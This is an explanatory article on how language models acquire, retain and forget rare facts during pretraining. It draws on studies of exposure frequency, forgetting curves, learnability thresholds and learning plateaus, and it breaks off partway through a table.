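# When language models learn rare and hazardous facts during pretraining

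## What pretraining is and what it means to have learned a fact

A large language model is a computer program that predicts text. It gains most of its abilities in a long first stage of training called pretraining. In this stage, the model is trained on trillions of words of web pages, papers and code, and learns to predict each next word from the words before it. It learns facts, such as the names of capital cities or the melting points of metals, as a by-product of predicting text that mentions them. A fact may appear in millions of documents or in only four or five.

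A model that can do arithmetic and answer questions about a given passage halfway through pretraining may or may not have learned rare technical facts by then. This matters to people who test models during training, because a model that fails a test of dangerous knowledge at the halfway mark might pass it at the end. It also matters to people who choose the training text. Some developers remove hazardous documents before training, which is called filtering, and whether this prevents the knowledge or only delays it depends on how models learn rare facts. Almost all of the research uses harmless subjects as stand-ins for hazardous ones.

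One finished model can have more general ability than another but recall fewer rare facts. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI whose training text, code and intermediate copies are all public. The strongest reasoning model in the family scores 96.2% on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, and 30.9% on PopQA, a set of short questions about people, places and works, many of them obscure. A model of the same size from the previous generation scored 49.2% on MATH and 37.2% on PopQA. The two models learned from different text, so the comparison doesn't show the order in which a single model gains general ability and rare knowledge during training.

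### How a training run proceeds

Training text comes in tokens, each a word or a piece of a word. Given the tokens so far, the model puts out a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the training program looks up the probability *p* of the token that really comes next. The penalty for a poor prediction, called the loss, is the negative logarithm of *p*. With logarithms in base two, researchers call it surprisal and measure it in bits:

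surprisal = −log₂ *p*

A probability of one half gives a penalty of 1 bit, and a probability of 1 in 1,024 gives a penalty of 10 bits. An untrained model with 50,000 possible tokens starts with a penalty near 15.6 bits. The training program then slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, in the direction that would have reduced the penalty. Each adjustment is based on a whole batch of text and counts as one training step.

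The 7-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3 trained on 5.93 trillion tokens from 3.87 billion documents. It processed them in batches of 4 million tokens, which took between 1.4 and 1.5 million steps.

The learning rate affects how far the parameters move in each step. In the Olmo 3 run, the rate rises for the first 2,000 steps and then falls gradually towards a tenth of its peak. In some newer runs, the decrease starts later. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) describes a model whose learning rate stayed flat for about 20 trillion tokens, and the main pretraining stage in *K2-Horizon* (2026) ends at the peak rate.

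The training text usually changes during the final fall. Many papers call this annealing phase mid-training. *Mid-Training of Large Language Models* (Mo, Shi and colleagues, 2025) surveys the practice and describes it as a combination of cleaner data, adjusted learning rates and longer documents. Olmo 3 used 100 billion tokens for this phase, less than 2% of its total. About a fifth of that text was synthetic mathematics, another fifth was code, and about 14% was question-and-answer material. The phase can be longer, as in *K2-Horizon*, where it used roughly 1.9 trillion tokens.

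A short annealing phase can still change a model a great deal. During annealing, the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 rose from 23.5 to 59.8 on a composite mathematics score, but only from 68.5 to 71.3 on a composite that consists largely of questions with free answers. Testing only before annealing would therefore have given a badly misleading picture of the final model's mathematics, but a roughly accurate one of its performance on the other composite. A different selection of text could have changed this pattern. The loss is a poor guide to these changes. In the German and English model, it dropped sharply as annealing began, which the developers attributed to the switch of dataset, so part of the drop may only mean that the new text is easier to predict.

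Researchers track learning through checkpoints, copies of the model saved partway through training. For *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training*, Chang, Tu and Bergen (2023) saved 222 checkpoints from each of five runs of a small model. After 100 steps, 99.8% of the tokens the models produced were "the", a comma or a full stop. After 1,000 steps, most outputs contained the phrase "of the first". By 10,000 steps, the models were generally finishing sentences coherently. The average loss fell smoothly, but the surprisal of individual tokens rose and fell, sometimes suddenly. *Seq vs Seq* (2025) provides checkpoints every 8.5 billion tokens along with the order of the training text, so researchers can look up which text the model was trained on between any two checkpoints.

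Tests on checkpoints from the middle of a run can underestimate what a model has learned. While the learning rate is high, a model can score worse than it would after the rate is lowered, even if it sees no new text. Ettinger and colleagues lowered the rate to zero at intervals for their 7-billion-parameter model and tested the result. This took too much compute for the 32-billion-parameter model, so they averaged the parameters of four neighbouring checkpoints instead. A fact that seems to appear at the very end of training may therefore have been present earlier, at a level the test could not detect.

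### Common facts and rare ones

Some things are mentioned in text far more often than others. Word counts roughly follow Zipf's law, under which the second most common word appears about half as often as the most common, the tenth appears about a tenth as often, and a very large number of words are rare. The names of people and places are distributed similarly. In *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026) counted 441 million mentions of China in the training text of OLMo 2 and 6.8 million of Luxembourg.

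Luxembourg is still far from rare, and a document can mention a country without stating any particular fact about it. For single facts, a useful measure is document frequency, the number of training documents that state the fact. A long-tail fact is one that very few documents state. The invented counts below show what document frequency means for a training run the size of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3's, if the documents are spread evenly through the text.

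| Fact | Documents that state it | Tokens from one to the next | Training steps from one to the next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is the capital of France | 2,000,000 | 3 million | less than 1 |
| The chemical symbol for tungsten is W | 60,000 | 100 million | 25 |
| A certain footbridge opened in 1931 | 500 | 12 billion | 3,000 |
| A discontinued floor varnish dried in six hours | 4 | 1.5 trillion | 370,000 |

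An exposure is one occasion on which the model trains on text that states the fact. The Paris fact has at least one exposure in nearly every batch, while the varnish fact has only four in the whole run. If those four were evenly spaced, a quarter of the run would pass between one and the next. Real documents are shuffled, so all four could fall by chance in the last tenth of training.

Models recall facts that appear often in their training data better than rare ones. Christoph, Ploner and colleagues (2025), in *From Data to Knowledge*, trained eight small models on Wikipedia and tested them on facts whose frequency the researchers had counted. The models were right on 26% to 33% of the facts that occurred fewer than 1,024 times, and on 79% to 89% of the rest.

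Every method of counting how often a fact appears in training text is approximate. Christoph and colleagues count every sentence that contains both halves of a fact, such as an aircraft and its manufacturer, which includes sentences that mention both without connecting them. Su, Wu and colleagues (2026) note the opposite error in *What Improves During Pretraining?*, where a search for exact wording misses passages that phrase the fact differently. Measuring rarity in a different source is worse. *Supposedly Equivalent Facts That Aren't?* (2025) finds a correlation of only 0.29 between how often things appear in the database Wikidata and how often they appear in a large body of training text. A document frequency is probably best treated as an order-of-magnitude estimate, and only if it was counted in the text the model was trained on.

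### Ways of testing whether a model has a fact

Recall means answering correctly from what the model has stored, with no source text supplied. Answering from a supplied passage is a different skill, so a model can read and reason very well and still not know a particular fact. The 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3, before any later training, scores 94.5 on SQuAD, where each question comes with the paragraph that contains the answer, but 49.0 on Natural Questions, where it has to answer without one.

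Researchers test recall in several ways, and these do not measure quite the same thing:

- They can read off the log probability that the model gives to the correct answer. This shows gradual progress long before the model would produce the answer by itself.
- They can let the model complete a sentence or answer an open question, and check what comes out.
- They can offer several answers and see which one the model selects, or to which one it gives the highest probability.

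In the footbridge example from the table, suppose each year is a single token. After the words "The footbridge opened in", an early checkpoint gives "1931" a probability of 0.1%, or 10 bits of surprisal. A later checkpoint gives it 4%, or 4.6 bits, which is considerable progress by log probability. But the later checkpoint gives "1930" 9%, so when it completes the sentence with its most likely token, it writes 1930 and fails. On a multiple-choice question with the options 1874, 1902, 1931 and 1965, it picks 1931 and passes, though it may have learned only that bridges of this sort date from about 1930.

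The gap is large in real models. When Ettinger and colleagues turned some open-question tests into multiple choice, a 32-billion-parameter model's score rose from 49.0 to 78.0 on Natural Questions and from 75.3 to 92.3 on questions from the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. Small models often score at chance on multiple choice, so for those the team used the log probability of the answer, divided by its length, as a more sensitive measure.

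*LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (Elhelo, Globerson and Geva, 2026) provides the best evidence about how a model learns single facts over time. It tracks 230 simple facts, such as capitals and official languages, through 105 checkpoints of an Olmo 3 model in six question formats. If the model kept each fact in one place, a fact it could retrieve in one format should also appear in any other format it had already mastered. In 47.9% of the testable cases, the fact did not appear when it should have. Facts that the model could produce in a fill-in-the-blank sentence reliably appeared in open questions, but facts that it could pick out in multiple choice often appeared late in sentence completion, or never. These facts are well known, and rare ones may be no more consistent across formats.

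*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) separates storage from recall. It counts a fact as stored if the model can supply it when given the Wikipedia text that leads up to it, and as known only if the model also answers four differently worded questions, two of which run from the answer back to the subject. Google's Gemini-3-Pro had stored 99.5% of the facts from popular pages and 94.5% of those from unpopular ones. It could directly recall 84.6% and 63.3% of those stored facts, respectively. When allowed to reason before answering, the model recalled many of the facts it had missed, especially the rare ones. A wrong answer about an obscure fact is therefore weak evidence that the model never learned it. However, the paper measures rarity by page views, and facts that appear in Wikipedia are far from the rarest.

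*Inside-Out* (2025) reports a more extreme case, in which a model failed to produce the correct answer in 1,000 attempts yet ranked it above every wrong candidate. Training after pretraining can also create this gap between recognizing an answer and producing it. In *Knowing but Not Saying* (2026), fine-tuning cut a model's score on open trivia questions from 63.1 to 43.8 but barely changed its multiple-choice accuracy on the same facts.

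A correct answer can also mislead, because a model can give one without knowing the fact. Chan and colleagues asked models questions such as whether France or Brazil is larger. Early in training, the models tended to choose the country they had seen mentioned more often, in this case France. Countries that are mentioned more often do tend to be larger, so this habit produces a fair number of correct answers.

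All this makes "learned" a matter of degree. Christoph and colleagues doubt that a clear yes-or-no definition exists, partly because a model can answer correctly at one checkpoint and wrongly at a later one. *LMEnt* (2025) reports such losses even for facts that had appeared in training more than a thousand times. Chang and colleagues smooth a token's surprisal curve and count the token as learned when surprisal has fallen halfway from chance to its lowest level. Such learning times are useful for comparing facts, as long as the test and the cut-off stay the same.

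### What "late" can mean

The claim that rare facts come late runs together three claims that need different evidence.

A model may learn a fact only after training on many tokens, so whether it learns the fact can depend on how long the run is. An older rule of thumb put the most efficient amount of training at about 20 tokens per parameter, but *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) notes that recent production models use hundreds or thousands. For a model with 7 billion parameters, the old rule gives 140 billion tokens, which the Olmo 3 run had passed before it was 3% complete. Most of a run can now come after the old rule's stopping point, which leaves time to learn facts the model would otherwise have missed.

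Average scores can hide this kind of late learning. Su and colleagues sorted benchmark questions by how much their likelihood varied between models trained on web text from different years. Early in training, models scored about equally well on the variable and stable questions. By the end, they scored 7.3 points higher on the variable ones. An overall score would not have shown this gap, though part of it comes from differences in difficulty, and the sorting does not measure rarity directly.

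"Late" may instead mean after some other ability, such as general reasoning. Establishing this requires testing the same checkpoints for both the fact and the ability. A fact learned after 4 trillion tokens is late by token count, but early relative to reasoning if the model only starts to reason well at 5 trillion. The choice of test can also reverse the order, since a model may recognize a fact in a multiple-choice question long before it can state that fact in answer to an open question.

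It may instead mean that only larger models learn the fact. Calderon and colleagues found that the share of facts not stored fell from 85% in the Gemma 3 model with 1 billion parameters to 23% in the one with 27 billion. Google also trained the larger Gemma models on more tokens, so size may not explain the whole difference. Comparing finished models also doesn't show when the larger one learned the extra facts during its training, which could have been early.

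## How one fact is learned and forgotten with each exposure

A single exposure rarely changes what a model answers, but it does change the probability that the model gives to the right answer. To measure that change, researchers need facts that cannot have appeared in the earlier training text. Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, made up such facts and inserted them into the pretraining of a real model. Several later studies reuse their texts or their method. (The first author is not the Chang who measured learning curves over 222 checkpoints.)

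### Inserting invented facts into a real training run

The team had OpenAI's GPT-4 write 120 encyclopedia-style passages about things that don't exist, such as the fortieth government of Mars. Each passage came with 15 test sentences, called probes, for a total of 1,800. Every probe ends in a short phrase, and the team measured how much probability the model being tested gave that phrase. For each passage, five probes repeat sentences from it word for word, five reword those sentences, and five require the model to combine several sentences of the passage.

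The researchers then resumed the pretraining of OLMo, an earlier model from the Allen Institute for AI, in versions with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. They started from checkpoints that had trained on about 170 billion, 500 billion and 1.5 trillion tokens. They restored the original settings and used the same kind of training text, so that apart from the inserted passages, training continued much as it would have originally. They inserted forty of the passages ten times with identical wording, once every 100 steps. They inserted another forty ten times with a new paraphrase each time, and the last forty only once. Training then continued on ordinary text for 1,500 steps while the team measured how much the models retained.

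The training program spreads the effect of each batch over a number of steps, so the full effect of an exposure takes a little while to appear. The paper therefore takes the highest log probability in the 50 steps after an exposure as its peak. It calls the immediate gain from one exposure effectivity. If ℓ is the log probability of the phrase that completes a probe, then:

effectivity = ℓ(at the peak) − ℓ(just before the exposure)

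Retainability is the fraction of the total gain that remains *t* steps after the last peak:

retainability(*t*) = [ℓ(*t* steps after the last peak) − ℓ(before the first exposure)] ÷ [ℓ(at the last peak) − ℓ(before the first exposure)]

Suppose a phrase starts at 10 bits of surprisal, falls to 6 bits at the last peak, and later rises to 8 bits. The model has kept 2 of the 4 bits of improvement, so retainability is 0.5. Retainability reaches 0 if surprisal returns to 10 bits.

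### What one exposure adds

In all the 7-billion-parameter runs, the log probability of the right phrase jumped after each exposure and then fell until the next one. The jump was largest for probes that repeat the passage, smaller for reworded probes, and smallest for those that combine several sentences. The jump was also largest the first time a passage appeared and roughly constant after that.

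Effectivity, the gain from one exposure, was higher in the 7-billion-parameter model than in the smaller one, even when both started at the same learning rate. It did not rise with more pretraining, and was no higher in a model trained on 1.5 trillion tokens than in one trained on 170 billion. The learning rate falls during pretraining, which could have hidden an improvement, but effectivity still did not rise when the researchers trained all three checkpoints of the larger model at one constant rate.

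Chang and colleagues conclude that long training doesn't make a model learn facts faster. They argue that models trained on more text learn more facts because they are exposed to more of them, more often. One exception is the 1-billion-parameter model at 170 billion tokens, whose log probabilities fluctuated much more than those of the other checkpoints. Small models may need a certain amount of training before they can gain facts steadily.

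### How quickly the gain fades

Retainability falls quickly at first and then more and more slowly. Plotted against the logarithm of the number of steps, it comes close to a straight line:

retainability(*t*₂) ≈ retainability(*t*₁) − *a* · log(*t*₂ ÷ *t*₁)

The paper calls this a power law, though the formula is logarithmic. The number *a* is the decay constant, and a larger value means faster forgetting. These are its values for the 7-billion-parameter model:

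| Wording of the ten exposures | Probe | 170 billion tokens | 500 billion | 1.5 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical | Same sentence | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Identical | Reworded | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| Identical | Combined | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| Paraphrased | Same sentence | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.18 |
| Paraphrased | Reworded | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.21 |
| Paraphrased | Combined | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.19 |

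Identical repetition gave larger jumps than paraphrase, but the gains usually faded faster. By the end of the experiment, the identical and paraphrased passages were at similar levels. The paper uses this to explain why models do better when developers remove duplicate documents from the training text. The advantage of paraphrase is fairly small, though. At 1.5 trillion tokens, it disappears for reworded probes and reverses for combined ones.

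Forgetting also looks slower at the last checkpoint in four of the six rows. This seems to be because the learning rate had dropped by then to about a third of its value at the first checkpoint. With a constant learning rate, the decay constant for identical passages and same-sentence probes did not fall across the three stages (0.29, 0.30 and 0.35).

A decay constant of 0.25 means that each tenfold increase in steps removes a quarter of the original gain. If the whole gain is there after 1 step, 75% is left after 10 steps, 50% after 100, 25% after 1,000 and nothing after 10,000. Each batch has about 4.2 million tokens, so 10,000 steps is 42 billion tokens. The actual fitted line starts slightly higher and reaches zero later, after about 25,000 steps (105 billion tokens) for identical passages at the middle checkpoint.

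The paper lists these zero points only as "log(Tokens)", with values from about 10.9 to 12.1, and doesn't give the base of the logarithm. The base is probably ten, because with natural logarithms a value of 11 would mean 60,000 tokens, a small fraction of one batch. In base ten, the values correspond to 72 billion to 1.1 trillion tokens.

The zero points are also extrapolations. The team measured the fading for about 1,500 steps, and by then the line for a decay constant of 0.25 still has 20% to 30% of the gain left. The estimate of 25,000 steps assumes that the line stays straight for about 17 times as long as the measured period, and the largest estimate assumes that it does so for more than 100 times as long.

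Cutting the batch from 2,048 sequences of text to 128 increased the effect of each exposure, but it also raised the decay constants to between 0.24 and 0.32 and lowered the zero points to between 1.7 and 8.7 billion tokens. Much of the drop in the zero points comes from measuring them in tokens, since a step with the smaller batch covers only a sixteenth as many. Counted in steps, the zero point for identical passages and same-sentence probes at the middle checkpoint falls only from about 25,000 to 11,000. Forgetting therefore seems to depend more on the number of training steps than on the amount of text processed.

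### The learnability threshold

If the gain from one exposure to a fact disappears completely after a certain time, gains can't accumulate when exposures are further apart than that, because each exposure starts from the same level as the one before. Chang and colleagues call the longest gap that still allows accumulation the learnability threshold. They propose that a model never learns a fact whose exposures are further apart than this, no matter how long pretraining lasts.

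Suppose the gain from each exposure fades separately, with a decay constant of 0.25, and lasts 25,000 steps. The total gain at any moment then depends only on the exposures within the last 25,000 steps. A longer run at the same rate doesn't increase their number, so the total levels off. The table shows where it levels off for facts on either side of the threshold, using the rarer facts from the earlier example and one in between. The last column gives the gain still present just before the next exposure, as a multiple of what one exposure adds.

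| Fact | Steps between exposures | Gain that has built up |
|---|---|---|
| A floor varnish, 4 documents | 370,000 | 0 |
| A fact in about 150 documents | 10,000 | 0.1 |
| A footbridge, 500 documents | 3,000 | 0.7 |
| The symbol for tungsten, 60,000 documents | 25 | about 110 |

The tungsten figure is far more than recall could require, and in practice the gains would shrink as the probability approached 1. The footbridge fact is well inside the threshold, yet the model never retains much more than the gain from a single exposure. So gains start to accumulate at the threshold, but a fact may have to appear much more often than that before a model can recall it. This is somewhat more pessimistic than the paper's account, in which any fact inside the threshold keeps gaining until the model can produce it.

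Gao, Zhang and Sun (2026), in *Learning Under Forgetting*, reach a similar result with a simpler model of forgetting, in which a stored fact loses a fixed fraction *d* of its strength at every step. An exposure comes with probability *p* per step and closes a fraction *η* of the gap to full strength. The average strength then settles at this share of the maximum:

(1 − *d*)*ηp* ÷ [*d* + (1 − *d*)*ηp*]

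With *η* = 0.2 and *d* = 0.001, a fact that comes up every 20 steps on average settles at 91% of full strength. One that comes up every 200 steps settles at 50%, and one that comes up every 2,000 steps at 9%. This ceiling rises smoothly with the rate of exposure, and longer training doesn't raise it. The formula describes independent facts in an idealized learner, and the accompanying experiments use small artificial tasks instead of language.

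Chang and colleagues present the threshold as a hypothesis and say it may differ from the zero points they estimated. They expect it to vary between facts, depending for example on how many related facts the text contains and whether the text contradicts itself over time. They tested only two batch sizes and did not check whether the models could state the invented facts when asked.

As in the footbridge example, gains can build up over many exposures before the model's answer changes. Suppose the right answer starts at 13 bits of surprisal and each exposure leaves a lasting gain of 1 bit. After ten exposures, the right answer has a probability of 12.5%, still behind a wrong answer at 20%. The eleventh exposure raises it to 25%, ahead of the wrong answer, and the model suddenly appears to know the fact. This is one reason recall can stay flat for a long time.

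*Train Once, Answer All* (2025) connects log probability to actual answers. Researchers took four of the invented texts and adjusted how often each appeared during pretraining based on the model's probe scores. They aimed for a score of 0.08 because earlier trials had shown how such scores relate to correct answers. The final model acquired the knowledge. This shows that well-timed exposures can keep a fact in a model, but the researchers didn't look for the minimum rate needed.

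### Later tests of forgetting and of the threshold

Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) provide the best independent forgetting curve in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*. They re-ran the annealing phase of OLMo 2 1B, which covers 50 billion tokens in 23,852 steps, and inserted 7,814 documents, nearly all of them real. They chose each one by coin flip from a pair of documents similar in length and difficulty, and left the other out. They then compared their run with the official one, which used the same text in the same order apart from the insertions. They measured how well the model predicts a whole document, not whether it knows a particular fact in it.

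For documents inserted once, the gain was 68% of the highest value measured after 1,000 to 2,000 steps, 39% after 4,000 to 6,000, and 19% after 12,000 to 16,000. Forgetting may look much slower here than in the 2024 experiment because checkpoints were available only every 1,000 steps. The first measurement came 495 steps after the exposure on average, when much of the gain may already have been lost. If the gain at step 495 is taken as 100%, the line from the worked example, which reaches zero at 25,000 steps, predicts 72%, 41% and 15% for the same three intervals. The close agreement is probably partly luck, since the batches were half the size and the learning rate was falling to zero. Still, the curve kept roughly the predicted shape for ten times longer than the original experiment had followed it. It is still unknown whether the gain ever reaches zero.

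Banaei and colleagues also found that the final model alone would have shown none of this forgetting, because documents inserted at the start of the phase affected it about as much as documents inserted near the end. The early documents had nearly four times the initial effect because the learning rate was high, but about four fifths of that effect was then lost, while most of the late documents' small effect remained. The larger gain and the larger loss wouldn't cancel out under another learning-rate schedule. In *Hubble* (2025), models trained on inserted text only early in training remembered it less well at the end than models trained on it late. Once the insertions stopped, the models began to forget even passages that had been inserted 256 times.

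The timing of exposures can matter a great deal even when their number is the same. Gao and colleagues trained a small network with strong built-in forgetting on the same examples in different orders. When the extra repetitions of certain associations came early, the network gave the right answers for those associations an average probability of 0.42. When they came late, that probability was 0.72, but the probability for everything else fell from 0.51 to 0.14. Without built-in forgetting, the order made almost no difference to the repeated associations. A document near the end of training may therefore do more to teach a model a long-tail fact than several early ones.

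Banaei and colleagues inserted some scientific papers into the training data up to 32 times and found that the gain grew almost exactly in proportion to the number of exposures, from 0.023 nats per token after one to 0.726 after 32. (A nat is a unit of log probability, equal to 1.44 bits.) The result supports the assumption that the gains from separate exposures add up, at least in this range.

In the same experiment, scientific papers that were in neither run became easier to predict by 0.042 nats per token, apparently because the altered run contained more papers of that kind. That is nearly twice the effect of inserting a paper itself. The improvement may reflect style and vocabulary more than facts, but it fits the expectation that related text changes how many direct exposures a model needs to learn a fact.

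*Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (Gu, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to testing the claim that longer training can't make up for a low rate. The researchers mixed short biographies of invented people into ordinary web text and varied the share of biographies. A model with 70 million parameters, trained on 320,000 biographies, recalled almost nothing when they made up 25% or less of the text, and began to improve steadily only above 30%. The model still recalled almost nothing when they trained it 16 times longer at a share of 20%, so that each biography appeared about 3,000 times. A model with 410 million parameters and four times as many biographies also failed after each had appeared about 200 times.

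This is strong evidence that a fact can appear too rarely to be learned in any practical length of training, but forgetting is probably not the reason. The 3,000 appearances were only about 170 million tokens apart, hundreds of times closer together than the threshold estimated for OLMo. Gu and colleagues attribute their result to limited capacity. A small model can store only so much, and storing the information that helps most often lowers its average loss the most. Rare biographies are therefore left out until the model is larger or they appear more often. Consistent with this, the model memorized many more biographies in total when it was trained on a random subset of them, so that each one appeared more often. The 120 passages about Mars and similar subjects took up almost no capacity, so this limit would not have affected that experiment. In real pretraining, a model could fail to learn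 a rare fact because of either forgetting or limited capacity, and making more capacity available would by itself ease only the second problem.

*What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?* (2026) took finished models and trained them repeatedly on documents with updated facts. The models learned little about places and people that had been rare in the original pretraining text, and nothing about several of them. They repeatedly learned and forgot facts about common ones. This shows that rarity in past training makes new facts harder to learn, an effect that the gap between exposures cannot explain. One model went through the documents 100 times. Its predictions of the text improved at first and then levelled off, while its recall of the facts peaked after three to five rounds and then collapsed. A model can therefore assign higher log probability to the training text without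 being able to use the fact.

None of these experiments tests the threshold directly. A direct test would repeat a fact at a fixed, long interval throughout a full pretraining run, in a model with spare capacity, and check whether any knowledge of the fact builds up. Forgetting and accumulation are well established, but the figure of 100 billion tokens is best treated as a rough guess for one model.

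### Whether models get worse at learning new facts

The finding that effectivity stays flat during pretraining seems to conflict with both the result that models become worse at taking in new knowledge as pretraining goes on and the result that they become better at keeping it. These two results also conflict with each other.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Entropy Decay During Language Model Pretraining Hinders New Knowledge Acquisition*, report the decline. Their explanation concerns the feed-forward layers, parts of the model that hold many stored vectors and add them together with different weights for each token. Knowledge entropy measures how evenly the weights are spread. If *pᵢ* is the average share of the total weight that goes to vector *i*, the entropy of a layer is

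*H* = −Σ *pᵢ* log *pᵢ*

and the knowledge entropy of the model is the sum over its layers. It falls steadily during the pretraining of OLMo, which means that the model relies more and more on a smaller set of vectors. Training changes a vector in proportion to its weight. New facts would therefore keep landing on the same busy vectors and overwrite what is there.

To test this, the team further trained OLMo checkpoints on about 210 million tokens of biomedical abstracts, with invented passages mixed in. They measured the percentage improvement in the log probability of the right phrases. The table shows the results for the 1-billion-parameter model at three learning rates.

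| Learning rate | 0.5 trillion tokens | 1.5 trillion | 2.3 trillion | 3.1 trillion (end of run) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 17.3 | 15.7 | 10.7 | 5.0 |
| 0.0004 | 25.2 | 24.8 | 21.4 | 18.8 |
| 0.0001 | 21.6 | 23.0 | 23.7 | 22.6 |

At 0.0004, the team's main setting, the final checkpoint learned clearly less than the earlier ones. It also lost more of its existing ability: its performance on six general benchmarks fell by 19.5%, compared with 10.5% for the earliest checkpoint. The final checkpoint assigned a lower log probability to passages that appeared only once than it had before the extra training.

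Much of the conflict arises because the studies covered different stretches of pretraining. Chang and colleagues stopped at checkpoints with 1.5 trillion tokens. Kim and colleagues also found almost no change between 0.5 and 1.5 trillion tokens at their main setting, and the decline came afterwards. The learning rate explains much of the rest. It normally falls very low by the end of pretraining, but Kim and colleagues suddenly raised it again on a model that had settled. At the lowest of their three rates, the final checkpoint learned slightly more than the earliest one, though it still lost more of its existing ability. The switch to biomedical text also matters, since the gap between early and late checkpoints was about half as large with general web text.

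The role of knowledge entropy is less certain. It tracks the decline very closely across checkpoints, but so would many other things that change steadily during pretraining. Better evidence comes from an experiment that strengthened the less active half of the vectors in the final model, which then learned more and forgot less. However, the model still did worse than a mid-run checkpoint with similar entropy, and the same change harmed the overall results of earlier checkpoints.

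Cao, Tang and colleagues (2023) found the opposite in *Retentive or Forgetful?*. They trained two older models, BERT and GPT-2, on 23 types of fact, such as birthplaces and official languages, one type after another in repeated cycles. Models with no pretraining forgot each type almost completely as soon as the next one began, and repetition hardly helped. Pretrained models also forgot at first, but they retained more with every cycle until they remembered all the types at once. The team then pretrained a BERT model and repeated the test at different stages of pretraining. By 80,000 steps, about 5% of the run, the model had changed from forgetting to retaining, and further pretraining improved its final scores.

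Unlike the other two tests, this one trained models on blocks of 10,000 similar facts with no ordinary text in between, and it measured what they retained after many cycles rather than what one exposure added. Related types of fact also interfered with each other, so learning about native languages damaged what the model had stored about official ones. Most importantly, the largest change came at a very early stage that Chang and colleagues didn't study. A plausible reading of all three tests is that models gain the ability to hold facts early in pretraining, learn new ones at a fairly steady rate for a long time, and become easier to disrupt near the end, mainly if someone raises the learning rate again.

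Ordinary pretraining doesn't do that, so the decline may matter little for rare facts that appear late in a run. *LMEnt* offers some support. Its models trained on Wikipedia with a falling learning rate, and the share of all facts that went from unknown to known was highest in the last fifth of training, when the learning rate was lowest. The peak came earlier for some kinds of fact, such as people's religions.

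## Why recall of facts appears after a plateau

In the experiment with invented facts about Mars and similar subjects, each exposure raised the probability of the right answer, but the models had already trained on at least 170 billion tokens. A new model can't benefit in the same way because it has no mechanism for looking up stored facts. To complete "The footbridge opened in", for example, a model has to use the bridge's name to look up a stored date. Until training has built this mechanism, a model can train on a fact many times and still be unable to recall it.

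### Separating recall from good guessing

In *How do language models learn facts?* (2025), Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues trained small models from scratch on biographies of invented people. Each person has a unique name and six attributes: birth date, birthplace, university, subject, employer and current city. The values are random, so a model can't work one out from another. A biography has one sentence per attribute, in random order. Each sentence gives the name and the kind of attribute before the value, so predicting the value requires recall.

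The team wrote 25 sentence patterns for each attribute. For each person, they used 20 patterns in training and kept five for testing, so a model couldn't succeed by repeating memorized sentences.

The baseline for comparison is a model that knows nothing about individuals. There are 200 universities, all equally common, so a model that has learned only this gives each one a probability of 0.5%, or 7.6 bits of surprisal. A model whose average surprisal for universities is lower than that must have learned something about particular people. The standard model had about 44 million parameters and trained for 16,000 steps on 128 biographies at a time. With 64,000 people, each person appeared about 32 times.

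### What happens during the plateau

The models quickly learned which values each attribute can take, which let them perform as well as possible without knowing anything about individual people. Their performance then stayed at this level for a long time, with accuracy near zero. They began to connect people with their attributes only after this plateau. The pattern was the same in models with up to 400 million parameters, at different learning rates and batch sizes, and in a network of a different design.

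The plateau's length was almost proportional to the number of people. Doubling the number of people halves how often each one appears, so the plateau ended after roughly the same number of biographies per person. This fits the idea that a model needs to see several biographies of a person before it can learn that the values belong to that person.

The model develops its mechanism for recalling facts during the plateau. This mechanism relies on attention, which determines how much each earlier word influences a prediction. In a trained model, an early attention layer combines the parts of a name, feed-forward layers use the result to retrieve stored information, and a late attention layer passes on the attribute needed to complete the sentence. The late layer also affects learning, because training corrects an error by tracing it back through the connections that produced it. If attention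 is spread over the whole sentence, little of the correction reaches the name.

To test this, Zucchet and colleagues saved a model's attention patterns at different stages, then restarted training from the beginning with the saved patterns in place of the model's own. Patterns from later in the plateau made learning faster, and patterns from after the plateau eliminated it. Patterns from steps 500 and 1,000 were worse than those of an untrained model. At that stage, the model attended mostly to words such as "studied at", which help it guess a typical university but don't identify the person. This is strong evidence for the explanation, because the experiment changed only the attention patterns.

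Wang, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Understanding Continual Factual Knowledge Acquisition of Language Models*, found a similar plateau in a model with 160 million parameters. During the plateau, the model's answers depended mainly on the sentence pattern and hardly on the person. They attribute this to frequency, because a sentence pattern recurs across thousands of people, while a full name appears only in one person's biographies. The model therefore learns what the patterns predict long before what the names predict. Some knowledge about names builds up during the plateau, but accuracy doesn't rise until the model has learned every part it needs.

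A follow-up by Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues (2025), in *The emergence of sparse attention*, derives the length of a plateau in a much simpler task. The model receives *T* tokens, each represented by *d* numbers, and only one token matters. It has to learn both which token to attend to and how to use it, and progress on either is slow until the other has improved. If the relevant token appears *B* times, the length of the plateau is roughly proportional to

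*T*√*d* ÷ *B*

Doubling the amount of irrelevant text doubles the length of the plateau, and repeating the relevant token once halves it. Small standard models showed the same tendencies, but with different exponents.

### Why uneven frequencies help at first

Some real people are mentioned more often than others. To imitate this, Zucchet and colleagues made the frequency of the *i*-th most common person proportional to *i*^(−α). With α = 0, everyone appears equally often, and with α = 1, frequencies follow Zipf's law. The plateau was shortest with α between 0.6 and 0.8, regardless of the number of people. A few very common people appear often enough for the model to build the lookup machinery, which then also works for everyone else. At higher values of α the benefit shrank, probably because the model memorized the few people who appeared most often.

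Rare people pay for this with fewer exposures. In a standard run, these values of α would give the following average numbers of biographies:

| α | Most common person | Person in the middle | Rarest person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32 | 32 | 32 |
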